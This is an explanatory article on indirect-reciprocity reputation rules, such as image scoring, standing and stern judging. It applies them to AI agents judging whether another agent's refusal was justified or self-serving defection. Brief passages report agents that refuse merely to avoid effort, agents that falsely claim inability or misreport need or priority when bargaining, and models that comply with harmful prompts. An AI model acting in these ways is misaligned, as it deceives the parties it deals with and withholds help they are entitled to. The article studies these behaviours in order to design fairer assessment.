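# Judging Whether Another Agent's Refusal to Help Was Justified or Defection

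## Why a justified refusal looks like defection

An agent may refuse to help another to spare itself the trouble, or because it has a good reason. Biologists, economists and game theorists have long studied how observers can tell these cases apart, because cooperation among strangers depends on it. The same problem now arises when AI agents from different organisations deal with one another. These agents are programs in which a language model plans and acts on someone's behalf.

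A purchasing agent asks a warehouse agent for a customer's delivery records, and the warehouse agent answers only "no". A freight agent sees the exchange. An hour later, the warehouse agent asks the freight agent for some of its spare capacity. The freight agent has to decide whether to give it, but can't tell from the "no" why the warehouse agent refused. The warehouse agent may refuse everybody to save itself work, in which case help for it would be wasted. Or the purchasing agent may have been trying to collect home addresses, in which case the warehouse agent did what a good partner should do.

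In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect agents to meet more and more counterparties from outside their own organisation, some of them unknown. They list reputation mechanisms among the defences against agents that bargain in bad faith. These mechanisms track an agent's conduct and show the record to later counterparties. They work only if identities persist, since an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new name. Many systems also lack the memory to keep such a record. According to *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), most treat every interaction as if it were the first. Even with a record of past refusals, the freight agent still couldn't tell whether they were justified if the record left out the reasons.

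### The donation game

Theorists study the problem using a very simple model, the donation game. One agent, the donor, can give up an amount c to provide another, the recipient, with a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither agent gains or loses anything. In a single round the donor does better by refusing, as *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) explains, but each act of help increases the two agents' combined payoff by b − c.

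*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes a version with real money, in which Swiss students could give up 2 francs so that another student received 4. Each student was a donor six times and a receiver six times. If everyone had always given, each student would have gained 12 francs. A student who always refused while the others always gave would have gained 24.

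Indirect reciprocity, in which those who help others later receive help from third parties, can keep people giving under these conditions. Milinski reduces it to two steps, in which A sees B help C and then A helps B. The students, who played under pseudonyms and could see each receiver's earlier choices, behaved roughly like this. In seven of the eight groups, the receivers who got money had on average a better record of giving than those who got none. Such a record, reduced to "good" or "bad", is an agent's standing, the reputation that observers currently assign to it.

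An agent that refuses to help can lose standing, and with it later help. Suppose that a refusal loses the refuser one later gift with probability p. The refuser saves c now and loses p × b on average later, so helping is the better selfish choice whenever p is greater than c/b, which is one half in the case of the francs. If observers cannot tell a justified refusal from defection, an agent that turns away a malicious requester also loses p × b on average, and under the same condition it would have been better off helping, from a purely selfish point of view.

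An agent refuses when it withholds help that someone asked for or that it could have given. Defection is a refusal made to avoid the burden of helping. A refusal is justified if the observers' rule, or a stated moral standard, does not count it against the refuser. Game theorists often call every refusal "defection", so what they call "justified defection" is a justified refusal here.

### What the observer can know

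Researchers sort an observer's information into orders. First-order information is whether the donor helped or refused. Second-order information adds the recipient's standing, and third-order information adds the donor's own standing before the act. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) classifies assessment rules, which turn an observed act into a new standing, in the same way. With two possible acts and two possible standings, a first-order rule can distinguish only two situations, a second-order rule four, and a third-order rule eight.

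Image scoring, the simplest first-order rule, lowers an agent's score for every refusal, but rules that use second-order information can excuse an agent for refusing to help a recipient in bad standing. The freight agent therefore needs to consider the purchasing agent's record as well as the refusal itself, and perhaps also the warehouse agent's own record up to that morning.

None of the three orders includes what the purchasing agent asked for. In the donation game this omission is harmless because help always benefits the recipient and injures nobody. Help involving delivery records, however, can harm someone. An agent with a spotless reputation can ask for something harmful, and an observer who relies on second-order information will then think worse of the agent that correctly refused. The orders also leave out whether the donor had anything to give.

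### Reasons for a refusal

A refusal has at least five possible explanations, and an observer needs different evidence to recognise each.

A refusal may be justified because the requester is in bad standing, which is what game theorists usually mean by "justified defection". An observer can establish this from the requester's record alone. A refusal may also be justified because the request is harmful, whoever makes it. To judge that, the observer has to know what was requested and have some idea of what the requester would do with the help.

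The refuser may also be unable to help. Some simulations in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) include "phenotypic defectors", agents whose strategy is to help but who lack the means, for instance because they have run out of resources. In these simulations, Roberts prevented 10% of the agents in each generation from helping. The scoring rule ignored why an agent refused, so one that lacked the means got the same score of −1 as one that never intended to help.

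An agent may be able to help but not have permission to. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a work on agents that deal with several parties at once, describes a scenario in which the chair of a conference committee asks an agent to explain a rejection to a paper's author. The agent may cite weaknesses in the paper's method. It must not reveal that two reviewers suspected plagiarism, that a third stepped aside because of a personal acquaintance, or how many reviewers there were. The author then asks whether any reviewer raised concerns about originality, and how many reviewers took part. The agent's instructions require it to decline politely and prevent it from giving the real reason. The author could easily mistake this for evasion.

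The last of the five reasons, avoiding the burden of helping, is the only one that is defection. A free-rider, an agent that takes help and gives none, has a strong motive to claim one of the other four. Reid and colleagues similarly warn that when AI agents bargain over a shared resource, an agent can misreport its priority or need.

Language models already give several of these reasons when they refuse their users. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by stated reason. The models appealed to ethics, which here includes harm, impropriety and illegality, in 70% of refusals. They cited their own rules or policies in 6% and inability in 1%, and gave no substantive reason in the other 23%. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave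 no reason in 92%. Since every prompt was harmful, the figures do not show how models explain refusing a harmless request.

The stated reason also determines where the blame falls. Li and colleagues point out that an appeal to policy places responsibility on an outside authority, while an appeal to ethics places it on the requester. A third party that has seen the request can check the claim "This request is harmful," but it usually cannot check "I am unable," because that claim is about the refuser's internal state.

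*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier, similar scheme that divides model refusals into those where the model cannot comply and those where it should not, with 16 categories in all. The paper expressly leaves open which refusals are appropriate. Correctly labeling the reason for a refusal does not settle whether the refusal was justified, because "not permitted" is an excuse only to someone who accepts the prohibition.

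### A worked example

How much should a bare refusal count against the refuser? Suppose that 10% of agents are free-riders that refuse every request. The other 90% refuse all harmful requests, which make up 5% of requests, and also refuse 2% of harmless requests because they are unable to meet them. The freight agent knows these rates but has no record of the warehouse agent.

A free-rider refuses with probability 1. Any other agent refuses with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069. Bayes' rule weighs each explanation by how common it is and by how strongly it predicts what the observer saw:

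P(free-rider | refusal) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.069) = 0.10 / 0.1621 ≈ 0.62

So one unexplained "no" raises the probability that the warehouse agent is a free-rider from 10% to about 62%. It may help to count heads. If 1,000 agents receive one request each, the expected numbers, rounded, are these:

| What the agent does | Free-riders (100) | Other agents (900) | Share of free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
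| Refuses a harmful request | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Refuses a harmless request | 95 | 17 | 85% |
| Refuses any request | 100 | 62 | 62% |
| Helps with a harmless request | 0 | 838 | 0% |

If the freight agent learns that the request was harmful, only the top row applies, and the probability returns to 10%. If it learns that the request was harmless, the probability rises to about 85%. The remaining doubt comes from the 17 willing agents that were unable to help. Proof that the warehouse agent had the means to help would rule them out, leaving only free-riders in this model.

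The observer's estimate returns to exactly 10% because everyone in the model, including free-riders, refuses harmful requests. Since both groups are certain to refuse, the observer learns nothing about the refuser from this kind of justified refusal and should return to its earlier opinion. The same is true of inability, provided that free-riders lack the means to help as often as other agents do.

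People seem to judge similarly, at least when the excuse is the requester's bad reputation. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) asked 600 people in Japan to rate someone who had helped or refused another person in three scenarios. Ratings of those who refused a person with a bad reputation clustered in the middle of the scale. In a later experiment, reported in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki, 2025), such a refusal left the refuser's reputation unchanged. Many theoretical rules instead give the refuser good standing. These rules aren't necessarily wrong, because an assessment rule also has to give agents an incentive to refuse the right requests, whereas Bayes' rule only estimates what kind of agent refused.

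The 62% figure depends heavily on how often harmful requests occur. Agents that hold things attackers want may receive far more of these requests than average. If half of all requests to the warehouse agent were harmful, a willing agent in its place would refuse 51% of the time, and a bare refusal would raise the probability that it is a free-rider from 10% to only about 18%. An observer that assumed the general rate of 5% would wrongly put that probability at 62%.

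The assumption that every agent refuses harmful requests is also too generous to current models. Those that Li and colleagues tested complied, fully or in part, with 21% of the harmful prompts. Suppose the willing agents in the example complied as often. Refusing a harmful request would then leave the probability that an agent is a free-rider at about 12%, which is little changed. But the observer would still learn something useful from the refusal, because it shows that this agent did not assist with harm on this occasion.

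### How one wrong verdict leads to others

The freight agent's verdict affects agents that never saw the original exchange, because it will next help or refuse to help, and others will judge that act in turn. Some reputation systems avoid this. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* describes a game in which challengers choose targets based only on how others have behaved as defenders. A challenger's choice of target does not enter its own record as a defender, so others don't have to judge whether the choice was justified. A donor, however, responds to a free-rider by withholding help, which is the same behaviour others use to recognise free-riders.

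Suppose the freight agent mistakes the warehouse agent for a free-rider and refuses to help it. A customs agent knows that the purchasing agent's request was harmful, so it still thinks well of the warehouse agent and thinks less of the freight agent for refusing a partner in good standing. When the customs agent later refuses the freight agent, any agent that trusts the freight agent will think less of the customs agent. All three agents have now lost standing with at least one other agent, though none of them refused in order to avoid the burden of helping.

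*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) traces such chains for AI agents that learn to play a donation game in which recipients rate their donors. An agent's act leads to a rating, which changes the agent's reputation and therefore what some later donor gives it. That donor's act then leads to another rating. Giving a rating has similar effects. If agent A marks down agent B, agent C may treat B differently, C's reputation may change as a result, and A may eventually have to deal with C. The chains branch at every encounter and can run to any length.

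Simulations by Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, give an idea of the size of the effect. Their 90 agents were split equally among those that always helped, those that always refused, and those that followed a rule under which a donor in good standing may refuse a bad recipient without losing that standing. Each agent kept its own opinions of the others. When nobody misread an act, the rule-followers all regarded one another as good. When observers misread 5% of acts, rule-followers regarded each other as bad 11.6% of the time. That is more than twice the error rate, so direct misreadings cannot account for all of it. The rest came from earlier disagreements leading to new ones.

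Milinski explains that to decide whether a refusal was justified, an observer must know whether the agent that was denied help was in good standing. If that agent had itself refused someone, the observer must judge that earlier refusal too, and so on back to one it already knows was justified or not. If information about any interaction in the chain is missing, the observer cannot judge the latest refusal.

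## Rules for scoring a refusal

Observers can avoid retracing the whole chain by storing a verdict at every step. Once they have labelled the purchasing agent "good" or "bad", the freight agent can judge the warehouse agent's refusal to help it from that label, without knowing how the purchasing agent got it. An assessment rule then gives the warehouse agent a new label. Theorists have argued since the late 1990s over how much such a rule has to take into account, especially whether it has to excuse an agent for refusing a recipient in bad standing.

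### Four assessment rules

*The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2017) compares four of the leading rules. The table shows the standing a donor receives under each.

| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
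| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Under all four rules, helping a recipient in good standing is good and refusing one is bad. The rules differ only for recipients in bad standing (the last two columns), where they cover every possible pair of verdicts. Simple standing is the most lenient, since a donor can lose its standing only by refusing a good recipient. Shunning is the strictest, since a donor that meets a bad recipient gets bad standing whether it helps or refuses.

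When the warehouse agent refuses to help a purchasing agent already in bad standing, observers who use simple standing or stern judging regard the refusal as justified. Those who use image scoring or shunning give the warehouse agent the same mark as a free-rider that refused an honest customer.

### From Sugden's standing to image scoring

The idea that an agent can refuse a recipient in bad standing and keep its own good standing is older than image scoring. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) describes a 1986 model by the economist Robert Sugden that includes it. In each round, one randomly chosen member of a group needs help, and every other member can provide some. Everyone starts in good standing and keeps it by helping needy members who are also in good standing. Members can refuse those in bad standing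 without losing their good standing. Sugden saw this as a kind of insurance, in which members contribute when others are in need, receive help when they need it, and lose their cover if they stop contributing.

Nowak and Sigmund tried a simpler rule, in which every agent starts with a score of zero, gains a point whenever it helps and loses a point whenever it refuses. A strategy is a threshold k, and an agent helps anyone whose score is at least k. They simulated 100 agents, with help raising the recipient's payoff by b = 1 and lowering the helper's by c = 0.1. Each generation they drew 125 random pairs, so each agent had 2.5 encounters on average, and agents with higher payoffs left more offspring. From a random mix of thresholds, the population settled within 166 generations on k = 0, the strategy of helping anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused. Cooperation evolved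 even though observers scored justified and unjustified refusals the same way.

Cooperation didn't last once Nowak and Sigmund let one offspring in a thousand adopt a random strategy. Discriminators, which help only those with a good reputation, drove out defectors. Unconditional helpers then slowly replaced the discriminators. Because they helped defectors too, defectors spread again and the cycle repeated.

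The two theorists used a simplified model with only two scores to work out when discriminators can hold out against defectors. The probability q that a donor knows the recipient's score must exceed c/b. Donors give strangers the benefit of the doubt, so a defector loses help only from those who know its record. The average number of rounds must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). For b = 3 and c = 1, that threshold is two rounds if donors know every score and five if they know only half.

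Nowak and Sigmund already saw the weakness of image scoring, which is that a discriminator lowers its own score by refusing to help a low scorer. They thought Sugden's rule was a good approximation to how indirect reciprocity works in human communities. Leimar and Hammerstein questioned image scoring in 2001, and according to Milinski, critics who used a more complex population structure showed that standing was better at establishing cooperation. Panchanathan and Boyd concluded in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity when agents make errors, whereas standing can.

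### Why image scoring fails once agents make mistakes

If a population consists entirely of discriminators that never make mistakes, and everyone starts in good standing, then everyone helps and no one ever meets a bad recipient. All four rules give the same results in this case because only the first column of the table applies.

Suppose an agent that means to help occasionally fails, perhaps because a message is lost. Observers take this as a refusal to help a good recipient and label the agent bad. The next donor to meet it must choose whether to help it. Let b = 3 and c = 1, and suppose the donor has a 0.9 chance of next needing help from a discriminator, which will help only if the donor is in good standing.

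If the donor refuses, it saves 1, but under image scoring it also becomes bad and so loses an expected 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. It ends up 1.7 worse off for doing what a discriminator should do. An unconditional helper in the same position gives up 1 and keeps its good standing, so it earns more than the discriminator. If agents copy whoever does well, unconditional helpers spread.

As unconditional helpers spread, fewer donors discriminate, so a bad label does less harm. When the chance of meeting a discriminator has fallen from 0.9 to one third, a refusal saves 1 and loses 1. Helpers then no longer have an advantage, but nothing stops the mixture from drifting further. At a chance of 0.3, a refusal saves 1 and loses only 0.9, so refusing everybody becomes profitable and defectors take over.

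Under image scoring, the gain from helping (p × b − c in the earlier notation) is the same whoever the recipient is. The donor therefore does best to help everyone if the gain is positive and no one if it is negative. Discriminating between recipients is never the single most profitable policy, even though image scoring relies on agents that do it.

Under simple standing, a donor who refuses the bad recipient saves 1 and loses nothing. A donor who refuses a good recipient still loses 2.7, so a selfish donor now has reason to treat the two differently. The same calculation for all four rules gives these gains from helping instead of refusing.

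| Assessment rule | Gain from helping a good recipient | Gain from helping a bad recipient | Most profitable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1.7 | 1.7 | Help everyone |
| Simple standing | 1.7 | −1.0 | Help only the good |
| Stern judging | 1.7 | −3.7 | Help only the good |
| Shunning | 1.7 | −1.0 | Help only the good |

Shunning looks as good as simple standing here, but it doesn't leave enough agents in good standing for helping to continue, which a rule also has to do. Suppose every agent is a discriminator, acts as a donor once a round, and fails in 5% of its attempts to help. Under shunning, an agent earns good standing only if it meets a good recipient and succeeds in helping it. The share of good agents therefore shrinks by 5% every round and falls below half after 14 rounds.

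A population that consists only of discriminators declines in the same way under image scoring, because any agent that refuses a bad one becomes bad itself. Under simple standing and stern judging, the decline stops at a level that Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016) derive in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*. Suppose g is the share of good agents and e is the rate at which attempts to help fail. A discriminator becomes good either by successfully helping a good recipient, with probability (1 − e)g, or by refusing a bad one, with probability 1 − g. In a steady state these probabilities add up to g, so g = 1/(1 + e). With 5% errors, about 95% of agents are in good standing at any time.

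Under image scoring, unconditional helpers allow defectors to spread, but they also keep the reputation system working. Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, explains that a discriminator with a bad image can repair it by helping a recipient with a good image, and unconditional helpers provide a supply of such recipients.

Both effects appear in simulations by Sasaki and colleagues, who placed 400 agents on a ring where each could help only its neighbours. Agents made errors 1% of the time and all shared the same opinions of one another. When the benefit of helping was large, stern judging and simple standing led to almost full cooperation. Under shunning, discriminators could take over the whole population, yet at most about 60% of acts were helpful. Image scoring produced at most about 80% cooperation, with discriminators in the minority, and it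 failed when each agent had many neighbours. In sparse networks, image scoring produced more cooperation when unconditional helpers were present than when the population contained only discriminators and defectors.

Image scoring and simple standing can be hard to tell apart when nearly everyone behaves well. *A second-order stability analysis for the continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2022) models standing and help as matters of degree. If everyone starts out good and fully helpful, the two rules differ only in how they score a donor that gives slightly less to a recipient whose standing is slightly worse. The size of that difference depends on the product of the two small deviations, so deviations of 1% produce an effect on the order of 0.01%. An earlier analysis by the same group missed the difference because it kept only effects proportional to a single deviation.

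### The leading eight

Simple standing works in the donation game, but a better rule might exist. In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa settled this for rules that use no more than third-order information by checking every possibility. Sigmund counts 2⁸ = 256 such rules, because a third-order rule can distinguish eight situations and gives one of two verdicts in each. Agents also need an action rule, which tells them when to help and can depend on the donor's own standing and the recipient's. That makes four situations and 2⁴ = 16 action rules, so there are 256 × 16 = 4,096 pairs in total.

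Most of the 256 assessment rules are nonsense, such as one that praises agents for refusing to help good agents. Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked for assessment rules under which a population cooperates and some action rule is stable. An action rule is stable if, once everyone follows it, a small minority following any other action rule, such as helping everybody or nobody, cannot do better. Only eight assessment rules met both conditions. Theorists call them the leading eight, and the next table shows the verdicts they share.

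| What the donor does | Donor was good | Donor was bad |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | depends on the rule | depends on the rule |
| Refuses a bad recipient | good | depends on the rule |

Three cells remain open, and the 2³ = 8 ways to fill them are the leading eight. The filled cells are needed to reward agents for helping good recipients, penalize them for refusing, and let a bad agent regain good standing by helping a good recipient. A good agent must also remain good when it refuses a bad recipient, or it has no reason to treat good and bad recipients differently. Image scoring and shunning both fail this last requirement.

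The table also shows why only two of the eight are second-order rules. A second-order rule ignores the donor's earlier standing, so its verdicts in the two columns must match. Since a good donor that refuses a bad recipient stays good, a bad donor that does the same must become good. The two rules differ only in how they judge helping a bad recipient, which simple standing approves and stern judging condemns.

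Ohtsuki and Iwasa tested each assessment rule against other ways of acting, but not against other assessment rules, so their result doesn't show that a population using one of the eight would keep it if some members began to judge differently. They also assumed public assessment, in which every observer holds the same opinion of each agent. This rules out disagreements like the one between the customs agent and the freight agent.

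Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019), in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, reach a similar conclusion without any labels. Donors in their model see what the recipient did last time and what the recipient's partner had done the time before. A strategy specifies whether to help in each of the four resulting cases, so there are 16 strategies. Agents sometimes fail to help or misread a record. Cooperation is stable in only two kinds of population. When donors give up little relative to the benefit of their help, unconditional helpers live alongside agents that refuse only those who refused a helper. When donors give up more, two more strategies can join them. One refuses everyone who refused last time, as a discriminator under image scoring would. The other, strangely, refuses only those who refused someone who had also refused. So agents that ignore the reason for a refusal can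 survive, but only in a population where others take it into account.

### Helping a recipient in bad standing

Under both stern judging and simple standing, an agent is justified in refusing to help a free-rider. Helping one is an offence under stern judging, on the view that such help lets free-riders continue, but under simple standing it is generosity that harms no one except the helper.

Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, make the evolutionary case for the stricter view. In their simulations, selection worked at more than one level, and stern judging emerged as the prevailing rule. They attribute its success to a lack of ambiguity, in that "implacable punishment is compensated by prompt forgiving". Under stern judging, exactly one act is right for any given recipient. The rule differs from simple standing in punishing those who help the bad, though both let a bad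 agent regain its standing with a single act.

Stern judging punishes helping a bad recipient, which gives stronger protection against the drift that ruins image scoring. In the worked example, an unconditional helper loses 1 each time it meets a bad recipient under simple standing, and 3.7 under stern judging. Bad recipients are rare in a cooperative population, so the smaller loss may be too weak to keep the number of unconditional helpers down.

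The gap matters even more when helping takes almost no effort, as it may when a software agent only has to answer a query. Suppose c is 0.01 instead of 1, with b still at 3. Under simple standing, an agent that refuses a requester in bad standing gains only the 0.01 it saves. Under stern judging it gains 2.71, because it also protects its standing. Simple standing therefore allows agents to refuse a known bad actor but gives them little incentive to do so, which is a problem if observers want them to refuse.

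But mistakes do more harm under stern judging. Suppose observers have wrongly labelled the warehouse agent bad, and the customs agent, which knows the label is wrong, helps it anyway. The customs agent would keep its good standing under simple standing, but stern judging labels it bad too, so other agents learn to avoid helping anyone whose label might be wrong.

Sigmund reports that in a population containing only followers of simple standing and stern judging, neither group has an advantage. If unconditional helpers or defectors are also present, stern judging does slightly better. These results hold only while everyone has perfect information. Once observers form private opinions, stern judging does far worse than simple standing.

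### When the refuser is itself in bad standing

Sigmund finds it rather odd that, under both second-order rules, a bad agent becomes good by refusing another bad agent. A defector that refuses everybody can therefore become good without changing its behaviour, as soon as it meets a bad recipient.

Panchanathan and Boyd write that standing requires information about intent, whereas image scoring requires only information about acts. In the donation game, the recipient's label has to serve as the evidence of intent, so refusing a bad recipient looks like punishment and refusing a good one looks like selfishness. A defector that refuses a bad recipient purely out of self-interest therefore looks the same as a discriminator.

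How much this matters depends on how many of the agents asking a defector for help are bad. Under either rule, a defector is in good standing if the last agent it refused was bad, and in bad standing otherwise. When 95% of agents are good, it is in good standing about 5% of the time and receives little help. If half of those who ask it for help are bad, it is in good standing half the time. An agent that guards something valuable, and so attracts many bad requesters, could be in good standing for long stretches while refusing everyone.

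Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, note that theorists had still not agreed on how to assess donors who refuse to help bad recipients. They propose a rule called "Staying", under which observers don't judge a donor whose recipient is bad. The donor keeps its previous standing whether it helps or refuses.

A good agent can then refuse a bad recipient and keep its good label, as under simple standing. A bad agent has to help a good one to recover, so a defector can no longer regain a good label by refusing other bad agents. Staying is also one of the leading eight, since it gives all the verdicts they share. It is a third-order rule because the donor's new label depends on its old one. It also fits the earlier Bayesian calculation, in which the observer learned nothing about the refuser from a refusal that both willing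 agents and free-riders would make.

### The case for simpler rules

Nowak and Sigmund defended image scoring as less demanding than standing, and its supporters never claimed that it judges refusals fairly. It needs only first-order information, which is whether the agent helped. An observer that uses standing must also know the recipient's reputation, and if it is wrong about that, it may mistake a deserved refusal for a selfish one.

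Brandt and Sigmund (2004), in *The logic of reprobation*, ran extensive simulations of the rules in which each agent kept its own list of opinions. Standing did better than scoring by most measures, but scoring could still sustain cooperation despite errors. They concluded that the results depend on details of the model, including how the number of interactions varies from agent to agent.

Such a detail can change the outcome in Nowak and Sigmund's own equations. Take b = 3 and c = 1 again, and let a few defectors enter an error-free population of discriminators and unconditional helpers. If everyone plays exactly two rounds, the defectors die out at once when discriminators make up more than two thirds of the population, and take over when discriminators make up less than half. In between, the defectors spread at first by exploiting the helpers, but this raises the proportion of discriminators,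 which then drive the defectors out. Frequent invasions therefore protect the population, and defectors win only if they stay away long enough for discriminators to drift below half. If instead each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, the middle range disappears, and defectors die out if discriminators make up more than about 37% of the population and take over if they make up less.

Image scoring can also survive in other models. Sigmund cites work, including a later paper he wrote with Brandt, in which agents get to know more of the other agents over time. Under suitable assumptions, the mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers then becomes properly stable and can repel defectors. Errors therefore destroy image scoring in the basic model, but some plausible additions restore it.

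One such addition is tolerance. Ulrich Berger showed in 2011 that a first-order rule can stably sustain cooperation if it overlooks single refusals. According to Sigmund, the observer can do this by sampling two of the recipient's past acts instead of only the latest. Suppose a discriminator refuses in 5% of its turns, always with good reason. An observer that judges it by one act will condemn it 5% of the time. If the observer samples two acts and condemns only when both are refusals, that rate falls to 0.25%, and it will still condemn a defector every time. Gaudeul and colleagues accept that Berger's result qualifies the common view that cooperation requires second-order information.

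Tolerant scoring protects justified refusals only because they are rare. An agent that turns down one honest request in twenty out of laziness gets the same leniency as one that turns down only free-riders. An agent with good reason to refuse half the requests it receives would fail the two-act test 25% of the time, because the observer doesn't consider whom it refused.

Agents can also avoid the problem if they are free to choose whom to help. Roberts compared image scoring under random pairing with a version in which agents could give to anyone in their group or to nobody. Random pairing produced the familiar cycles, while free choice brought cooperation almost to its maximum. A donor could choose a good recipient without first refusing a bad one, so discriminating no longer lowered its own score.

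This may also partly explain eBay's success, which Sigmund offers as evidence that first-order assessment can work. Its ratings recorded customers' satisfaction with a trading partner and took no account of the raters' own reputations, yet they supported a high level of honesty. A buyer who passes over a badly rated seller leaves no refusal on record. The warehouse agent could not refuse unnoticed, because the purchasing agent asked it directly and the freight agent saw the answer.

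The strongest practical objection to second-order rules may be the resources needed to gather their information. Somebody has to watch encounters and keep the standings up to date. In the 2016 model by Sasaki and colleagues, some discriminators give up k of their payoff to support this work, while others use the same shared list without contributing. The two groups otherwise behave identically and receive the same help, so contributors always end up with exactly k less. They die out, nobody maintains the list, and cooperation collapses. This happens under every assessment rule, including image scoring. Second-order rules are more vulnerable only insofar as their information takes more resources to collect. Sasaki and colleagues point out in their network study that better communication technology reduces this disadvantage.

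The 2016 paper's remedy is to collect the fee before anyone plays and to mark those who haven't paid. Discriminators then help only recipients that are both in good standing and paid up. Under simple standing or stern judging, a population of paying discriminators is stable if

(1 − e)/(1 + e) × (b − c) > k

where e is again the rate of failed help. With b = 3, c = 1 and 5% errors, agents can afford a fee of up to about 1.8 per round. The basic calculation assumes that the system always knows who has paid, although allowing for some mistakes leaves the main result in place.

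The fee also changes which refusals count as justified. An observer must approve when a donor refuses to help an agent that hasn't paid, even if that agent has always helped others. Under stern judging, the observer must also condemn a donor that helps such an agent.

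## Errors, private opinions and second-hand reports

Most of the results so far assume public assessment. Agents from different organisations may have no common list of standings, or may not trust the one they have. Each agent then forms private opinions from the acts it has seen and the reports it has heard. Second-order rules are especially sensitive to this, because an observer judges a refusal by its own opinion of the recipient, which may differ from the one the donor acted on.

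### How one disagreement leads to the next

Suppose the customs agent saw the request for home addresses and therefore regards the purchasing agent as bad. The freight agent did not see it and still regards the purchasing agent as good. Both now watch a packing agent deal with the purchasing agent.

Under simple standing, both observers approve if the packing agent helps, so they still disagree only about the recipient. If it refuses, the customs agent excuses the refusal and the freight agent condemns it, so they now disagree about two agents. Under stern judging, they disagree about the packing agent whatever it does, since one of them always thinks it should have done the opposite. Under shunning, they disagree about it only if it helps. Image scoring ignores the recipient's standing, so both observers reach the same verdict.

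Rules that excuse justified refusals avoid the weakness of image scoring, but they sustain cooperation only while observers agree about who deserves to be refused. *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) describes how disagreements start. Two observers may have seen the same agent in different encounters, or one of them may have misread an act. Theorists call the resulting problem the punishment dilemma.

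Disagreements can eventually divide a population into hostile groups. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) reports this for judging, one of the leading eight rules. Judging resembles stern judging but also condemns a bad agent that refuses to help another bad agent. Under private assessment, it produces many hostile groups and the least cooperation of the eight. Members of one group see their refusals to help outsiders as justified, while the outsiders see them as defection.

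A single error can change who belongs to these groups. *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance* (2025) examines what happens when one agent mistakenly judges a member of its own group to be bad. Sometimes the population returns to its original groups, and sometimes the group splits. Errors can also move an agent from one group to another.

### How many agents keep a good reputation?

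A short calculation can roughly estimate how much damage private opinions do. Take a large population of discriminators, and let g be the probability that an observer regards a given agent as good. Assume the donor and the observer form their opinions of the recipient independently. The donor helps if it regards the recipient as good, so there are four possible combinations of the donor's and observer's opinions.

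| Donor's opinion of the recipient | Observer's opinion of the recipient | Probability | What the observer thinks it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | g² | help for a good recipient |
| good | bad | g(1 − g) | help for a bad recipient |
| bad | good | g(1 − g) | refusal of a good recipient |
| bad | bad | (1 − g)² | refusal of a bad recipient |

Image scoring approves the first two rows, which add up to g. Simple standing approves every row except the third, for a total of 1 − g(1 − g). Stern judging approves the first and last rows, where the donor and the observer agree, for a total of g² + (1 − g)². Shunning approves only the first row, g².

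Suppose observers record the wrong verdict with probability e. If a rule approves an act with probability a, the observer forms a good opinion with probability (1 − e)a + e(1 − a), which equals (1 − 2e)a + e. This is equivalent to judging correctly with probability 1 − 2e and otherwise picking a verdict at random. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* makes the same adjustment for public assessment.

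The result is the next value of g. Repeating the step until g stops changing gives the value in the table, which is for an error rate of 1%. The last column shows how often an observer condemns a donor that refuses.

| Assessment rule | Next value of g | Long-run g | Refusals condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | (1 − 2e)g + e | 0.50 | 99% |
| Simple standing | (1 − 2e)(1 − g(1 − g)) + e | 0.91 | 90% |
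| Stern judging | (1 − 2e)(g² + (1 − g)²) + e | 0.50 | 50% |
| Shunning | (1 − 2e)g² + e | 0.01 | 99% |

Discriminators help whenever they consider the recipient good, so g is also the share of encounters in which the donor helps. If everyone held the same opinions, g would be 0.99 under both simple standing and stern judging, and observers would condemn only 1% of refusals.

Under stern judging, g declines quickly. If everyone starts out good, it falls to 0.99 after one round, 0.97 after two, 0.87 after four and 0.50 after eight, when an observer's opinion of an agent is no more informative than a coin toss. The decline speeds up because every new disagreement about a recipient creates others about the agents that deal with it.

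Simple standing produces a much higher share of good opinions (g = 0.91), but it hardly protects agents that refuse. A donor that thinks badly of a recipient is usually in the minority, so if it refuses, about nine in ten observers condemn it, even though the donor's own opinion of the recipient justifies every refusal in this population. g stays high mainly because observers approve of all help, and help is common.

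Under simple standing, the share of bad opinions is roughly the square root of the error rate, e. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100, from 1% to 0.01%, therefore reduces that share only from about 9% to 1%.

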